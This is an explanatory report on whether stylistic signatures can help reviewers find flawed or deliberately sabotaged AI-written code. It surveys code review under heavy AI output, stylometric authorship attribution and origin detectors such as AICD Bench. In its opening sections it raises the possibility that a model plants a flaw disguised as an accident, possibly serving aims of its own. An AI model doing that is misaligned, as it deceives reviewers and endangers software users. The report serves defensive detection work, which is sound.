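# Detecting subtly flawed or sabotaged code written by AI systems

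## Code review, security flaws and the idea of a stylistic signature

Large language models now write a large part of the world's new software, and some of their code has security flaws. Most of these flaws are accidents, but a person can also plant one on purpose and make it look like an accident, and a model could conceivably do the same. Models may also have stylistic habits, such as how they name variables or space out a function. Researchers have studied such habits mostly to work out who or what wrote a program. Whether the habits could also help someone find flaws is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how programmers check each other's work.

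### How a change gets into a program

A software team usually keeps its code in a shared repository, with one main version that everyone builds on. To change something, a programmer starts a branch, a separate line of work, and saves the edits there in steps called commits. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version.

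On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, each pull request has its own page. The page includes a description, the discussion so far, the results of automated tests and a diff of the changed lines (GitHub, *About pull requests*). It also shows alerts from code-scanning tools and any missing approvals (GitHub, *Pull requests*). Reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises the code until somebody merges the change or closes the request.

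This form of code review grew out of code inspection, a more formal procedure with meetings and fixed roles, and replaced it, as Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Teams use review to catch defects, but also to spread knowledge of the code and share responsibility for it.

Code review works as long as people can read code roughly as fast as others write it. In September 2026, more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests began with a draft by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision), up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in a month, according to GitHub figures that EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI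 generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not become more common, which He and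 colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because developers have to notice a flaw before they can revert it.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in the summer of 2026, putting different questions to different subsets. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted writing, 60% said they met pull requests that were too large more often, and 13% said less often. For subtly incorrect code, the figures were 40% and 26%, and for developers who could not explain or justify their own change, they were 49% and 26%. These are impressions from a single firm, and they don't measure how many flaws got through, but the interviews lend them some support. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work lightly and a newcomer's closely. Now they can't tell how much thought the colleague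 gave to a change, and one developer complained that every pull request needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

In public repositories, reviewers may not read the code at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. A stylistic signature would be useful in these conditions because reviewers who cannot read everything carefully could use it to decide where to look first.

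### Flaws and the catalogues of flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. The formal definition that NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces in *Vulnerabilities* (2022) adds that exploiting the flaw harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means that someone can read or alter what they should not, or stop the system from working.

Two public catalogues with similar names track security flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains, lists *types* of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists *particular* vulnerabilities in particular products, with one record for each, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE type can lie behind many CVE records. The difference matters when reading research on AI-written code, because a program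 with a CWE weakness has a known kind of fault that may or may not be exploitable in that program, while a CVE record means that somebody found and published a real vulnerability in a real product.

Static analysis is the automatic inspection of source code without running it. Compiler warnings are a simple form of it, and more elaborate tools trace how data moves through a program. These tools are better at finding flaws with a recognisable pattern than flaws that consist of something missing. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the catalogue entry for missing authorization (code that never checks whether a user is allowed to perform the requested action), rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "limited". Many programs have home-made permission systems that a tool does not recognise. Many also have functions that are rightly open to everyone, so a tool that reported every absent check would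 raise a lot of false alarms. The entry rates manual analysis as "moderate" and warns that people may not cover enough of the code in the time they have.

### Accident or sabotage

An example in the same entry shows how little a flaw can reveal about its author. Members of a message board can send each other private messages. The program requires a correct name and password, then displays whichever message the member requests. It never checks whether the message was addressed to that member, so any member can read anyone's messages.

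Suppose one programmer left the comparison out because the login seemed to be protection enough, and another left it out in order to read other people's messages. The first flaw is accidental, meaning that its author did not intend it. Such a flaw can appear even when the original code was written carefully, since MITRE notes that authorization weaknesses can also arise when a single-user program becomes a multi-user one. The second flaw is deliberate, or sabotage, because its author put it in on purpose and meant it to pass unnoticed or to look like a mistake. The two files can be identical to the last character, in which case the code alone cannot show which programmer intended the flaw.

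Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 documented flaws partly by whether someone had introduced them intentionally, because the two kinds call for different remedies. If most flaws are accidental, more review and testing should help. If the serious ones are malicious, review and testing are much less likely to help, and an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers or spend more on penetration testing, in which testers attack the system themselves. The researchers granted that "characterizing intention is tricky" but expected the distinction to work in practice, since nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as something useful while abusing its user's access) by accident. That seems right for Trojan horses, but it doesn't help with the message board.

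GitHub's annual report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) uses "bugdoor" for a flaw of the message-board kind, one planted to look like an ordinary bug. The broader term "underhanded code" covers any code that looks correct to a reader but is designed to misbehave. Many of the contest samples that Wheeler (2020) collected for *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* exploit common programming mistakes.

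Practitioners have no settled method for telling malicious code from accidental bugs. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a March 2025 discussion among 18 practitioners from 17 organisations. They agreed that intent can only be inferred from what a commit does, and that accidental bugs and malicious code can do the same things. Some treat every commit as possibly malicious. One participant said that a single commit reveals little, but that everything a user has committed over time reveals more. That history can also mislead, however. The attacker behind the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, had first built up a record of harmless contributions.

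A reviewer of AI-written code loses one more source of evidence. A human author is normally still around to answer questions, but as *Agentic process evidence* points out, there is no colleague left to ask once an agent's session ends. The word "deliberate" also has a broader meaning for AI-written code. It covers flaws that a user instructed the model to write, flaws that somebody trained it to write, and, if models have aims of their own, flaws that serve those aims.

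### Reading an author from the code

Code stylometry measures habits of naming, layout and structure in source code, usually to infer who or what wrote it. Picking the likely author from a list of candidates, human or model, is called authorship attribution. An origin detector only classifies code as written by a human, a model or both.

Some of the habits are visible in the text, such as how often blank lines occur. Others appear in the syntax tree, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a compiler builds from the text. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) measured several hundred features for *AICD Bench*, a large test of origin detectors, including the depth of this tree and the number of loops, conditions and function definitions. They also trained neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which features to use. Their reasons for wanting such detectors include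 security, academic integrity and plagiarism.

A provenance record is an explicit note of where code came from, unlike an inference from the code's style. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied attaches a "created-by-ai" label to pull requests that it attributes to AI. Such a label can be missing or wrong, but reading it requires no statistical analysis.

### How to score a detector

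Any detector makes two kinds of error, so measuring its performance takes at least two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, combines both into one figure and can hide a high rate of either error.

A hypothetical test uses ten pieces of code, five written by humans and five by a model. Detector A labels all ten as model-written. Detector B labels three of the model's pieces and three of the human pieces as model-written.

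| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 60% |
| F1 for "model" | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| F1 for "human" | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Neither A nor B is useful, since each flags human code exactly as often as model code. B does respond to something in its input, though not the right thing, whereas A could work without reading its input at all. The 50% figure doesn't show this difference.

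The lower rows do. For each class of answer, F1 combines precision $P$ (of the items the detector put in this class, the share that belong there) with recall $R$ (of the items that belong there, the share it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Detector A never finds a human piece, so its F1 for "human" is zero. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Orel and colleagues chose it because the classes in their data differ in size.

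Scores also depend on the mix of items. If nine of the ten pieces come from a model, which is about the proportion of AI-labelled pull requests that He and colleagues saw by the end of their study, the same Detector A is 90% accurate and its macro-F1 rises to 0.47. So even a macro-F1 means little without knowing what a constant answer would have scored on the same items.

The base rate of sabotage, meaning how common it is before any detector runs, appears to be very low. The *2020 State of the Octoverse* reports that only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent developers about vulnerabilities in software they relied on concerned explicitly malicious activity. The figure is old and includes only recognised malice, so a planted flaw that passed for a mistake would be counted in the other 99.8%.

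Finally, a detector may be used on code unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The code may be in another programming language, serve another purpose, or come from a model built after the detector was trained. The detector's score on familiar code may not hold in any of these cases.

### What signature-based review would need

A team could run every incoming code change through a program that analyzes its style, and use the results to choose which changes to review more closely. This would find flaws, including sabotage, only if five claims are true.

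1. *Model-written code is recognisable.* A detector can tell it from human code clearly better than guessing, or a constant answer, would.
2. *Recognition carries over to new models and mixed authorship.* The detector still works on models released after its training, and on code that a person and a model wrote together.
3. *Origin or style predicts flaws.* Knowing that a model wrote a change, or that the change has a certain style, shifts the odds that it contains a vulnerability.
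4. *Deliberate flaws leave a trace that accidents do not.* On the message board the missing check itself was the same in both cases, so the trace would have to lie in the code around it or in a pattern across many changes. Which signals could reliably separate the two was among the open questions in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the record of an earlier industry meeting. Someone who wants only to find accidental flaws can do without this claim.
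5. *Alarms are few enough to act on.* At the real base rate, enough of the flagged changes turn out to be flawed that reviewers with twice their old workload go on checking them.

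## Identifying the author of a program, human or model

The idea that a language model's code might be recognisable comes from earlier research on human programmers. Computer scientists have tried to identify who wrote a program from its style since at least 1989, as Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) note in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*. By 2015 they could do this very accurately for programs written for coding contests. Later work on models uses much of the same method and has most of the same limits.

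### Programmers in a coding contest

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, used programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone solves the same problems. Because entries for one problem all do the same job, style accounts for more of the difference between them than it would in an ordinary project. There, one person might write the user interface and another the database code, and a classifier could tell the two apart by subject matter alone.

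In the main tests, each programmer had nine solutions in C or C++, averaging about 70 lines. The researchers trained a classifier on eight of the nine and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until every solution had been used as the test. The classifier's input was a long list of numbers, or features, computed from each program. Layout features include the share of blank lines and whether an opening brace gets its own line. Word features include counts of every name and keyword, the length of lines, and the number of inputs a function takes.

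The remaining features come from the program's syntax tree. Take a program of two lines:

```
total = price + tax
print(total)
```

Its tree, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
program
├── assignment
│   ├── total
│   └── addition
│       ├── price
│       └── tax
└── call
    ├── print
    └── total
```

The inner nodes (assignment, addition, call) are operations, and the leaves are the names they work on. A programmer who dislikes temporary variables would write `print(price + tax)` instead, which gives the same output but removes the assignment and puts the addition directly under the call. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted these pairs of connected nodes and measured how often each kind of node occurs and how deep it lies. Blank lines, indentation and comments don't affect these features. The pairs were the most informative features, and on their own they usually did about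 as well as the full set.

For 250 programmers the list ran to about 120,000 features, largely because each distinct word gets its own count. To find the useful ones, the researchers computed each feature's information gain:

$$IG(A, M_i) = H(A) - H(A \mid M_i)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the author $A$ before anyone looks at the program, and $H(A \mid M_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains once feature $M_i$ is known. With 250 equally likely authors, $H(A)$ is $\log_2 250$, or about 8 bits. If exactly half of them always indented with tabs and the other half with spaces, knowing which one a program used would remove one bit. Eight perfectly reliable, unrelated habits like this could identify one author among 250, and eleven could identify one among 1,600. Real habits are unreliable and overlap, so a classifier needs many more, but the arithmetic helps explain why identifying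 an author from a much longer list need not be much harder. The researchers identified 928 features as the most important. About 44% were syntactic and only 1% concerned layout.

The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees, which are unrelated to syntax trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a program's features, ending in an author's name. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training programs and can use only a few randomly chosen features at each step, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest outputs the name that the most trees produce.

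| Candidate programmers | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 62 | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| 250 | 95.1% to 98.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 92.8% | 0.06% |

The paper's abstract gives 94% accuracy for 1,600 programmers, but the detailed results give 92.83%. The range for 250 programmers covers three tests. The lowest figure is for people who had all solved the same nine easy problems, and the highest is for people whose problems differed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspect that when the problems differed, the classifier was partly recognising the problems, which they had chosen contest code to avoid.

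Syntactic features contributed most to accuracy. With 62 programmers, they reached about 97% on their own, while all the other features combined reached about 88%. Programmers were also easier to identify from their solutions to harder problems. Among contestants who had solved fourteen problems, accuracy was 99.3% on the harder seven and 95.6% on the easier seven. The method was much less accurate in Python, where the researchers had fewer features, and identified the right one of 229 programmers 54% of the time.

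### From people to models

A researcher can have a language model write as many programs as an experiment needs, which makes its authorship easier to study than a person's. But models are also harder to tell apart than people, because different companies train them on much the same public code and a model can imitate many styles.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, built a dataset called LLM-AuthorBench from 300 task templates. One template asks for a C program that sorts an array of a given number of integers. They filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks and gave these to eight models from 2024 and 2025, which produced 32,000 programs in total. They checked that the programs compile, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest.

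Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, is built from CodeT5+, an existing neural network for code. CodeT5+ has an encoder that turns a program into numbers and a decoder that writes new text from those numbers. Naming an author requires no new text, so the researchers replaced the decoder with two small layers that convert the encoder's numbers into one probability for each candidate model. They then trained the network on labelled programs, without a hand-made list of features, so that the right candidate tends to get the highest probability. The classifier processes only the first 512 tokens (short pieces of text) of a program.

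The two-way test used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two closely related OpenAI models. The classifier was right 97.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The five-way test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier was right 95.40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was least accurate on DeepSeek's programs, recognising 723 of 800 and attributing most of the others to Llama, Claude or GPT-4.1.

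Much of this signal was in the comments. When asked for a program that prints one line, GPT-4o added a comment explaining the printing, but GPT-4.1 did not. When Bisztray and colleagues removed all comments, the accuracy of an older text classifier, BERT, fell from 92.65% to 85.45% in the five-way test, which about doubled its mistakes. Measurements of structure hardly mattered by comparison, changing the accuracy of the simpler classifiers in the two-way test by no more than about 0.4 percentage points. It had been nearly the reverse for the contest programmers, whose code was identified mostly by its structure.

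The high scores may also come from similarities between the training and test programs. Each template produced about 107 programs across the eight models, so unless the researchers kept whole templates out of the training set, it contained programs very similar to most of the test programs. They did try the classifier on new prompts, and it gave the right answers with 99% and 100% confidence. That is encouraging, but high confidence doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be over many programs.

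### JavaScript without its names or comments

Web developers routinely run JavaScript through tools that strip out comments to make files smaller, so comments can be missing even when nobody is hiding anything. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the C study, tested how much of a model's style remains after this kind of compression. They gave 250 server-programming tasks to 20 models, ten times each, producing 50,000 programs. One compressed version of each program had no comments, spacing or line breaks. For another compressed version, a tool shortened the names of variables and functions. Accuracy in identifying the model was nearly the same on both, so the full results cover only the version with shortened names.

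| Candidates | Original code | Shortened names | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | 95.8% | 90.0% | 20% |
| 10 models | 93.6% | 89.7% | 10% |
| 20 models | 86.0% | 83.6% | 5% |

These figures are for CodeT5-JSA, a slightly modified version of the C classifier. The abstract gives 94.6% for ten models and 88.5% for twenty on the original code, probably from a slower training run at higher numerical precision.

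Removing the names lowered the score by less than six points in every test, an improvement on the C result. It is less clear how well this would hold in practice, because Tihanyi and colleagues list a separate training time for each version of the code, so they apparently trained the classifier for compressed programs on compressed programs. If so, compressed code still contains information about its author, but a classifier trained on ordinary code might do badly on it.

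The researchers infer that what survives is structure, and above all data flow, meaning which values a program computes from which others. (In the two-line program, `total` depends on `price` and `tax`.) They compared pairs of programs from three models on scales from 0 to 1 and took the typical values:

| Similarity of | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs of words and symbols | 0.25 | 0.04 |
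| Syntax trees | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Data flow | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Tihanyi and colleagues call data flow the clearest signal. Its gap is hardly wider than the gap for words, but it should hold up better when the names change. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the table compares the programs themselves and a classifier may be responding to something else in them.

The researchers also generated 500 programs for tasks outside the training set, and the accuracy of one five-way classifier fell by only 1 to 2%. So at least within server-side JavaScript, the classifier had learned more than the answers to its 250 training tasks.

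Related models were harder to separate. BERT reached 97.9% with five models from different families but only 90.2% with five GPT models, and it mostly confused variants of the same release. New variants appear all the time, so identifying the exact model may not be practical for long. For this reason, Orel and colleagues require detectors to identify only the model's family.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, tackle the old problem of subject matter inside the classifier. They collected 91,804 programs in four languages from DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT, all for the same set of practice problems, with and without comments. Their method treats the numerical representation of a program as a sum:

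$$h = h_{\text{task}} + h_{\text{model}}$$

During training, the classifier compares programs that different models wrote for the same task and estimates what they have in common, $h_{\text{task}}$. It subtracts this and identifies the model from the remainder alone. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used shared contest problems for much the same purpose.

### When the author may not be on the list

All these model classifiers divide all the probability among a closed list of candidates, so they attribute a program by anyone else to one of those candidates. An open-list method can also return "none of these".

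A classifier can label an author as unknown when its best match is weak. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a random forest on code by 30 programmers and treated the author of a file as unknown whenever fewer than 15% of the trees agreed on a name. This rule rejected all 420 files they tested by 30 other people. It also rejected 6 of 150 files by the original programmers, 4 of which the forest had attributed correctly. That is a good trade-off, but the margin was narrow, since one outsider's file reached 14.7% agreement.

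The results for AI systems are less clear. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The method maps each pull request to a point so that requests by the same agent lie close together, and it treats a point far from every known group as the work of an unknown agent. Ghaleb left each agent out of the training in turn and measured how well the method identified its requests as unknown. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the unknown agent is rated less familiar than one from a known agent, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The average was 0.837, which Ghaleb considers good enough for choosing what to review but not for deciding who wrote it.

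The method can also add a new agent from ten labelled examples without retraining, but the resulting classification is not very accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.674 over all five agents.

Attribution is also possible without a list of candidates. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, test whether a set of programs came from one suspect model, using the probabilities that the model assigns to the code. They report AUCs of 0.9 or more with about 2,000 samples. The method could suit an audit of a large archive, but a reviewer with a single pull request has far fewer samples.

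### What changes in a real repository

Shared repositories pose difficulties beyond the unknown author. The contest and benchmark programs were short, each had a single author, and the candidates all worked on the same tasks, none of which is normal in a shared repository.

Bogomolov and colleagues tested how accurately a classifier could identify human programmers on data closer to ordinary software projects. Their classifier was 98% accurate with 40 authors on an existing set of Java projects, each written by a single person. On more realistic data with only 21 developers, it was 22% accurate. That is better than the roughly 5% expected from guessing, but far too low to support an accusation. They point to the developer's work context, which includes the project's subject, the team and its coding rules. If each author in a dataset has just one project, a classifier can identify the author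 by recognising the project. Programmers' habits also change over time.

A change to a repository may also be very small. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) took fragments from C++ files on GitHub that several people had worked on. In a sample of 15 programmers, more than half the fragments were a single line of code. With 106 programmers, the classifier attributed about 73% of individual fragments correctly. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers averaged the results over at least 15 fragments by the same person, but this requires knowing which fragments share an author. An account name can show this for a human programmer, but it is less helpful when one account submits some code by a person and some by two or three different models.

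These studies mostly avoid code with shared authorship. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues left it to future work, and Bogomolov and colleagues explain that researchers tend to pick single-author projects because even a small fragment of other projects may have several authors. Dauber and colleagues credited each line to whoever last changed it, so a line that one person wrote and another corrected would count as the second person's. Labels for AI work are also inexact. Of the 6,618 pull requests that Ghaleb's dataset classed as human, 334 contained explicit evidence of AI help, such as a line naming the tool.

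Real pull requests contain strong clues to which agent made them, but mostly outside the code. In an earlier study of the same 33,580 requests, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) reached an overall F1 of 97.2% using features from the commit messages, the description and the code. That average depends heavily on Codex, which accounts for 65% of the data. The classifier identified only 57% of the requests from Claude Code, the rarest agent.

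*AgenTag* tests the kinds of evidence separately. On a more balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages together gave an F1 of 0.890, and the added code alone gave 0.589. Adding the code to everything else did not help. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and all of them did poorly. The test may somewhat understate how well code identifies an author, because it used only the first 4,000 characters of each change and general-purpose encoders without further training, whereas Bisztray and colleagues trained theirs for the task. An agent is also not the same as a model, since some of these products can run on models from more than one company. Even so, the result seems discouraging for anyone who hopes to recognise an author from the code in a pull request.

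The textual clues carry over to unfamiliar projects fairly well. When no repository appeared in both the training and the test data, macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.738. Training on older requests and testing on newer ones gave 0.749. Scores fell further on unfamiliar programming languages, ranging from 0.433 for HTML to 0.713 for Rust.

Authors can also disguise their style. Bisztray and colleagues cite published work that misled two leading attribution methods, including one by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in 99% of attempts.

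### What a reviewer could do with the name

Suppose none of these problems existed, and a reviewer could learn for certain which model wrote the message board with the missing check. Knowing the model might be useful after someone had found the flaw. Guo and colleagues give vulnerability triage and incident investigation as reasons to identify the model, and a team that knew one model had made this mistake could review that model's other contributions.

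Knowing who or what wrote a program is much less useful before anyone has found the flaw. The researchers trained these classifiers on programs labelled by author, not on programs labelled safe or unsafe. If the same model wrote one version of the message board that checks who is asking for a message and another that doesn't, a perfect classifier would return the same name for both. Testing whether style can predict flaws would require examples of both flawed and sound code.

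## Telling model-written from human-written code: the AICD Bench tests

A reviewer deciding where to look first may only need to know whether a model wrote a change, not which model. Telling model-written from human-written code is easier than picking one author from twenty. Several origin detectors are more than 99% accurate on code that resembles their training data, but many detectors have done no better than guessing on other code.

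### Two kinds of detector

Most origin detectors are classifiers trained on labelled code. They work much like the classifiers that identify individual models, but with only two labels. GPTSniffer is an early example. Its developers took CodeBERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of code, and trained it further on programs labelled as written by humans or by ChatGPT. *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains* (Khamitov, 2026) recounts that GPTSniffer was right more than 95% of the time, though its developers tested it only on Java and only against ChatGPT. A classifier like this can also mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference in style.

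Likelihood methods don't need labelled examples. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing among the more likely ones. A detector can run a finished program through a language model to get the probability of each of its tokens. Models tend to choose more predictable tokens than people do, so a program made up of very probable tokens is more likely to have been written by a model.

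Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known method of this kind, compares the author's choices with the ones the language model would have made:

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in the program $x$. The term $\mu$ is the average total the model would get if it chose each token itself, given the real text before it, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of those totals. The higher $d$ is, the more the program looks like a model's work.

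This works less well on code, because the rules of a programming language leave the author fewer choices. Anyone who has typed `print(total` will almost certainly type the closing bracket next. If the language model gives that bracket a probability of 0.99, it adds $\ln 0.99$, or about −0.01, to the sum no matter who wrote it. The variable's name is a freer choice. Suppose a model calls it `total`, which has a probability of 0.5, and a programmer calls it `amt`, which has a probability of 0.05. These names add −0.7 and −3.0, a difference of 2.3. The average difference per token is then about 1.15 if half the tokens are free choices like this one, but 0.23 if only a tenth are. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) gives these constraints as the reason that code is harder to classify than ordinary language.

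### Unfamiliar code

AICD Bench contains about two million pieces of code in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models. Orel and colleagues built it on an earlier collection called Droid, adding newer models and two languages. They left out files with fewer than 6 or more than 300 lines and anything that would not parse, so the code is tidier than what reviewers usually see.

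The simplest of the benchmark's three tasks is to say whether a human or a model wrote a piece of code. The training data for this task is 500,000 Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic problems like the ones on contest and practice sites. The test data is a million pieces of code in eight languages, and it includes research code and general-purpose software as well as solutions to algorithmic problems.

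| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason (5% sample) | 0.623 |
| *Random guessing* | 0.457 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.450 |
| *Always the commoner answer* | 0.438 |
| Best trained detector (a support vector machine using word counts) | 0.431 |
| Best neural network (DeBERTa) | 0.341 |
| CodeBERT | 0.286 |
| Six detectors using syntax-tree features | 0.180 |

No trained detector did as well as guessing. The lowest scores are easier to understand with a little arithmetic. A constant answer gets an F1 of zero for the class it never names, as the hypothetical Detector A did. If the other class makes up a share $s$ of the test data, its F1 is $2s/(1+s)$, so

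$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

Always giving the more common answer scored 0.438, so the more common class made up 78% of the test data. That class was probably human code, since Khamitov reports that a labelled sample from a closely related test was 77.7% human. Always giving the rarer answer would score 0.22/1.22, or 0.180. Six detectors got this score, so they appear to have labelled everything as model-written.

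Orel and colleagues also looked for code samples that every detector misclassified. They found some human-written samples but no model-written ones, and concluded that the detectors are good at identifying AI code but struggle with the variety of human code. The first conclusion seems too generous, because a single detector that labeled everything model-written would guarantee that every model-written sample was classified correctly at least once.

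Splitting the test by language and by domain (what the code is for) shows where the detectors failed. These scores are averages over the detectors:

| Domain | Languages seen in training | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training (algorithmic problems) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| New (research code, general software) | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The detectors scored lower on code in a new language and much lower still on code from a new domain. In a new domain, it made no difference whether they had been trained on the language. If the new domains had roughly the same mix of human and model code as the whole test, 0.20 is close to the score a detector would get by labeling everything model-written.

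Part of the reason is that habits vary with the purpose of the code. Research code often has long explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithmic problems have few. Orel and colleagues examined which parts of the text influenced the neural networks and found that the networks gave too much weight to conventions of contest programming, such as a class named `Solution`. The support vector machine relied more on names, associating `answer`, `result` and `index` with models, and `nums`, `pos` and `cur` with people. Programmers use names like these in any language, which may be why the support vector machine beat the neural networks.

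This is a problem for code review, because most code in a shared repository does not solve contest problems. A team could train a detector on its own code, but would first need to know which parts a model wrote.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, beating the trained detectors without any training for the task. It scored 0.572 with a plain question and 0.623 with a prompt that listed signs to look for, such as dense comments and very consistent formatting, and told it to reason silently before giving a one-word answer. The same kind of detailed prompt lowered the score of Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, from 0.585 to 0.549.

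### Better results in an open contest

Orel and colleagues deliberately used ordinary detectors on AICD Bench, because they wanted to show that the benchmark worked, not to get the best possible scores. Other teams did aim for high scores in a contest the same researchers organised on nearly the same problem, Task 13 of SemEval-2026, an annual series of contests in language processing. The part of the contest on telling human-written from model-written code used the same three training languages, again with only algorithmic problems, and tested on eight languages and on new domains. The organisers' own CodeBERT classifier scored 0.305, close to CodeBERT's 0.286 on AICD Bench, so the two tests seem about equally hard.

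Many teams scored well above that. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, also used CodeBERT and came sixth of 81 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.737. They trained on two of the languages at a time and used the third to check how the classifier handled a language it had not been trained on. On a labelled part of the test data, its error rate was 14% for C++ and Java, which were in the training data, and about 20% for JavaScript and C, which were not.

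Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a score of 0.789, although their table marks a run that scored 0.730 as the official entry. They adapted Qwen language models of three sizes to answer with a single token, 0 for human or 1 for machine.

| Model size (parameters) | Code like the training data | Contest test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.991 | 0.450 |
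| 32 billion | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| 72 billion | 0.996 | 0.789 |

The detectors scored almost the same on familiar code, but on the contest test the smallest was only about as good as guessing. Berdichevsky and colleagues attribute their results partly to making small adjustments in training, going through the data only once, and discarding most of the Python so that each language counted equally. More aggressive training raised scores on familiar code but lowered them on unfamiliar code.

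Detectors in the contest often failed by flagging too much code as model-written. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) describes a CodeBERT entry whose score fell from 0.994 on its training data to 0.353 on the test. It found 88% of the model-written code, but only 22% of the code it flagged was model-written. About 22% of all the test code was model-written, so flagged code was about as likely to be model-written as code picked at random.

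A better cut-off can fix part of this. A detector usually outputs a probability and flags anything above 0.5. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.480 that way with a Gemma model. When they flagged only the programs it gave a probability of 1, the same model scored 0.698 and came tenth. So some of the poor AICD Bench scores may come from detectors that had picked up a useful signal but flagged too readily. But the right cut-off depends on how much of the code is model-written, which a team reviewing real changes may not know. The contest made choosing a cut-off easier by giving entrants 1,000 labelled pieces from the test data, which Skurla and colleagues used, with the organisers' permission, to choose between versions of their detector. The contest was harder than practice in another way, because the rules barred entrants from using any other training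 data.

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a higher score of 0.845, but their figures don't fit the contest's test data. According to the paper, the detector recognised 93.8% of model code and 76.0% of human code, wrongly flagging the other 24%, and 79.4% of what it flagged was model-written. These figures can all be true only if about half the test data was human-written, and they imply an accuracy of about 85%, not the 89.2% the paper gives. With the contest's 22% share of model-written code, the same error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.76, similar to the other good entries.

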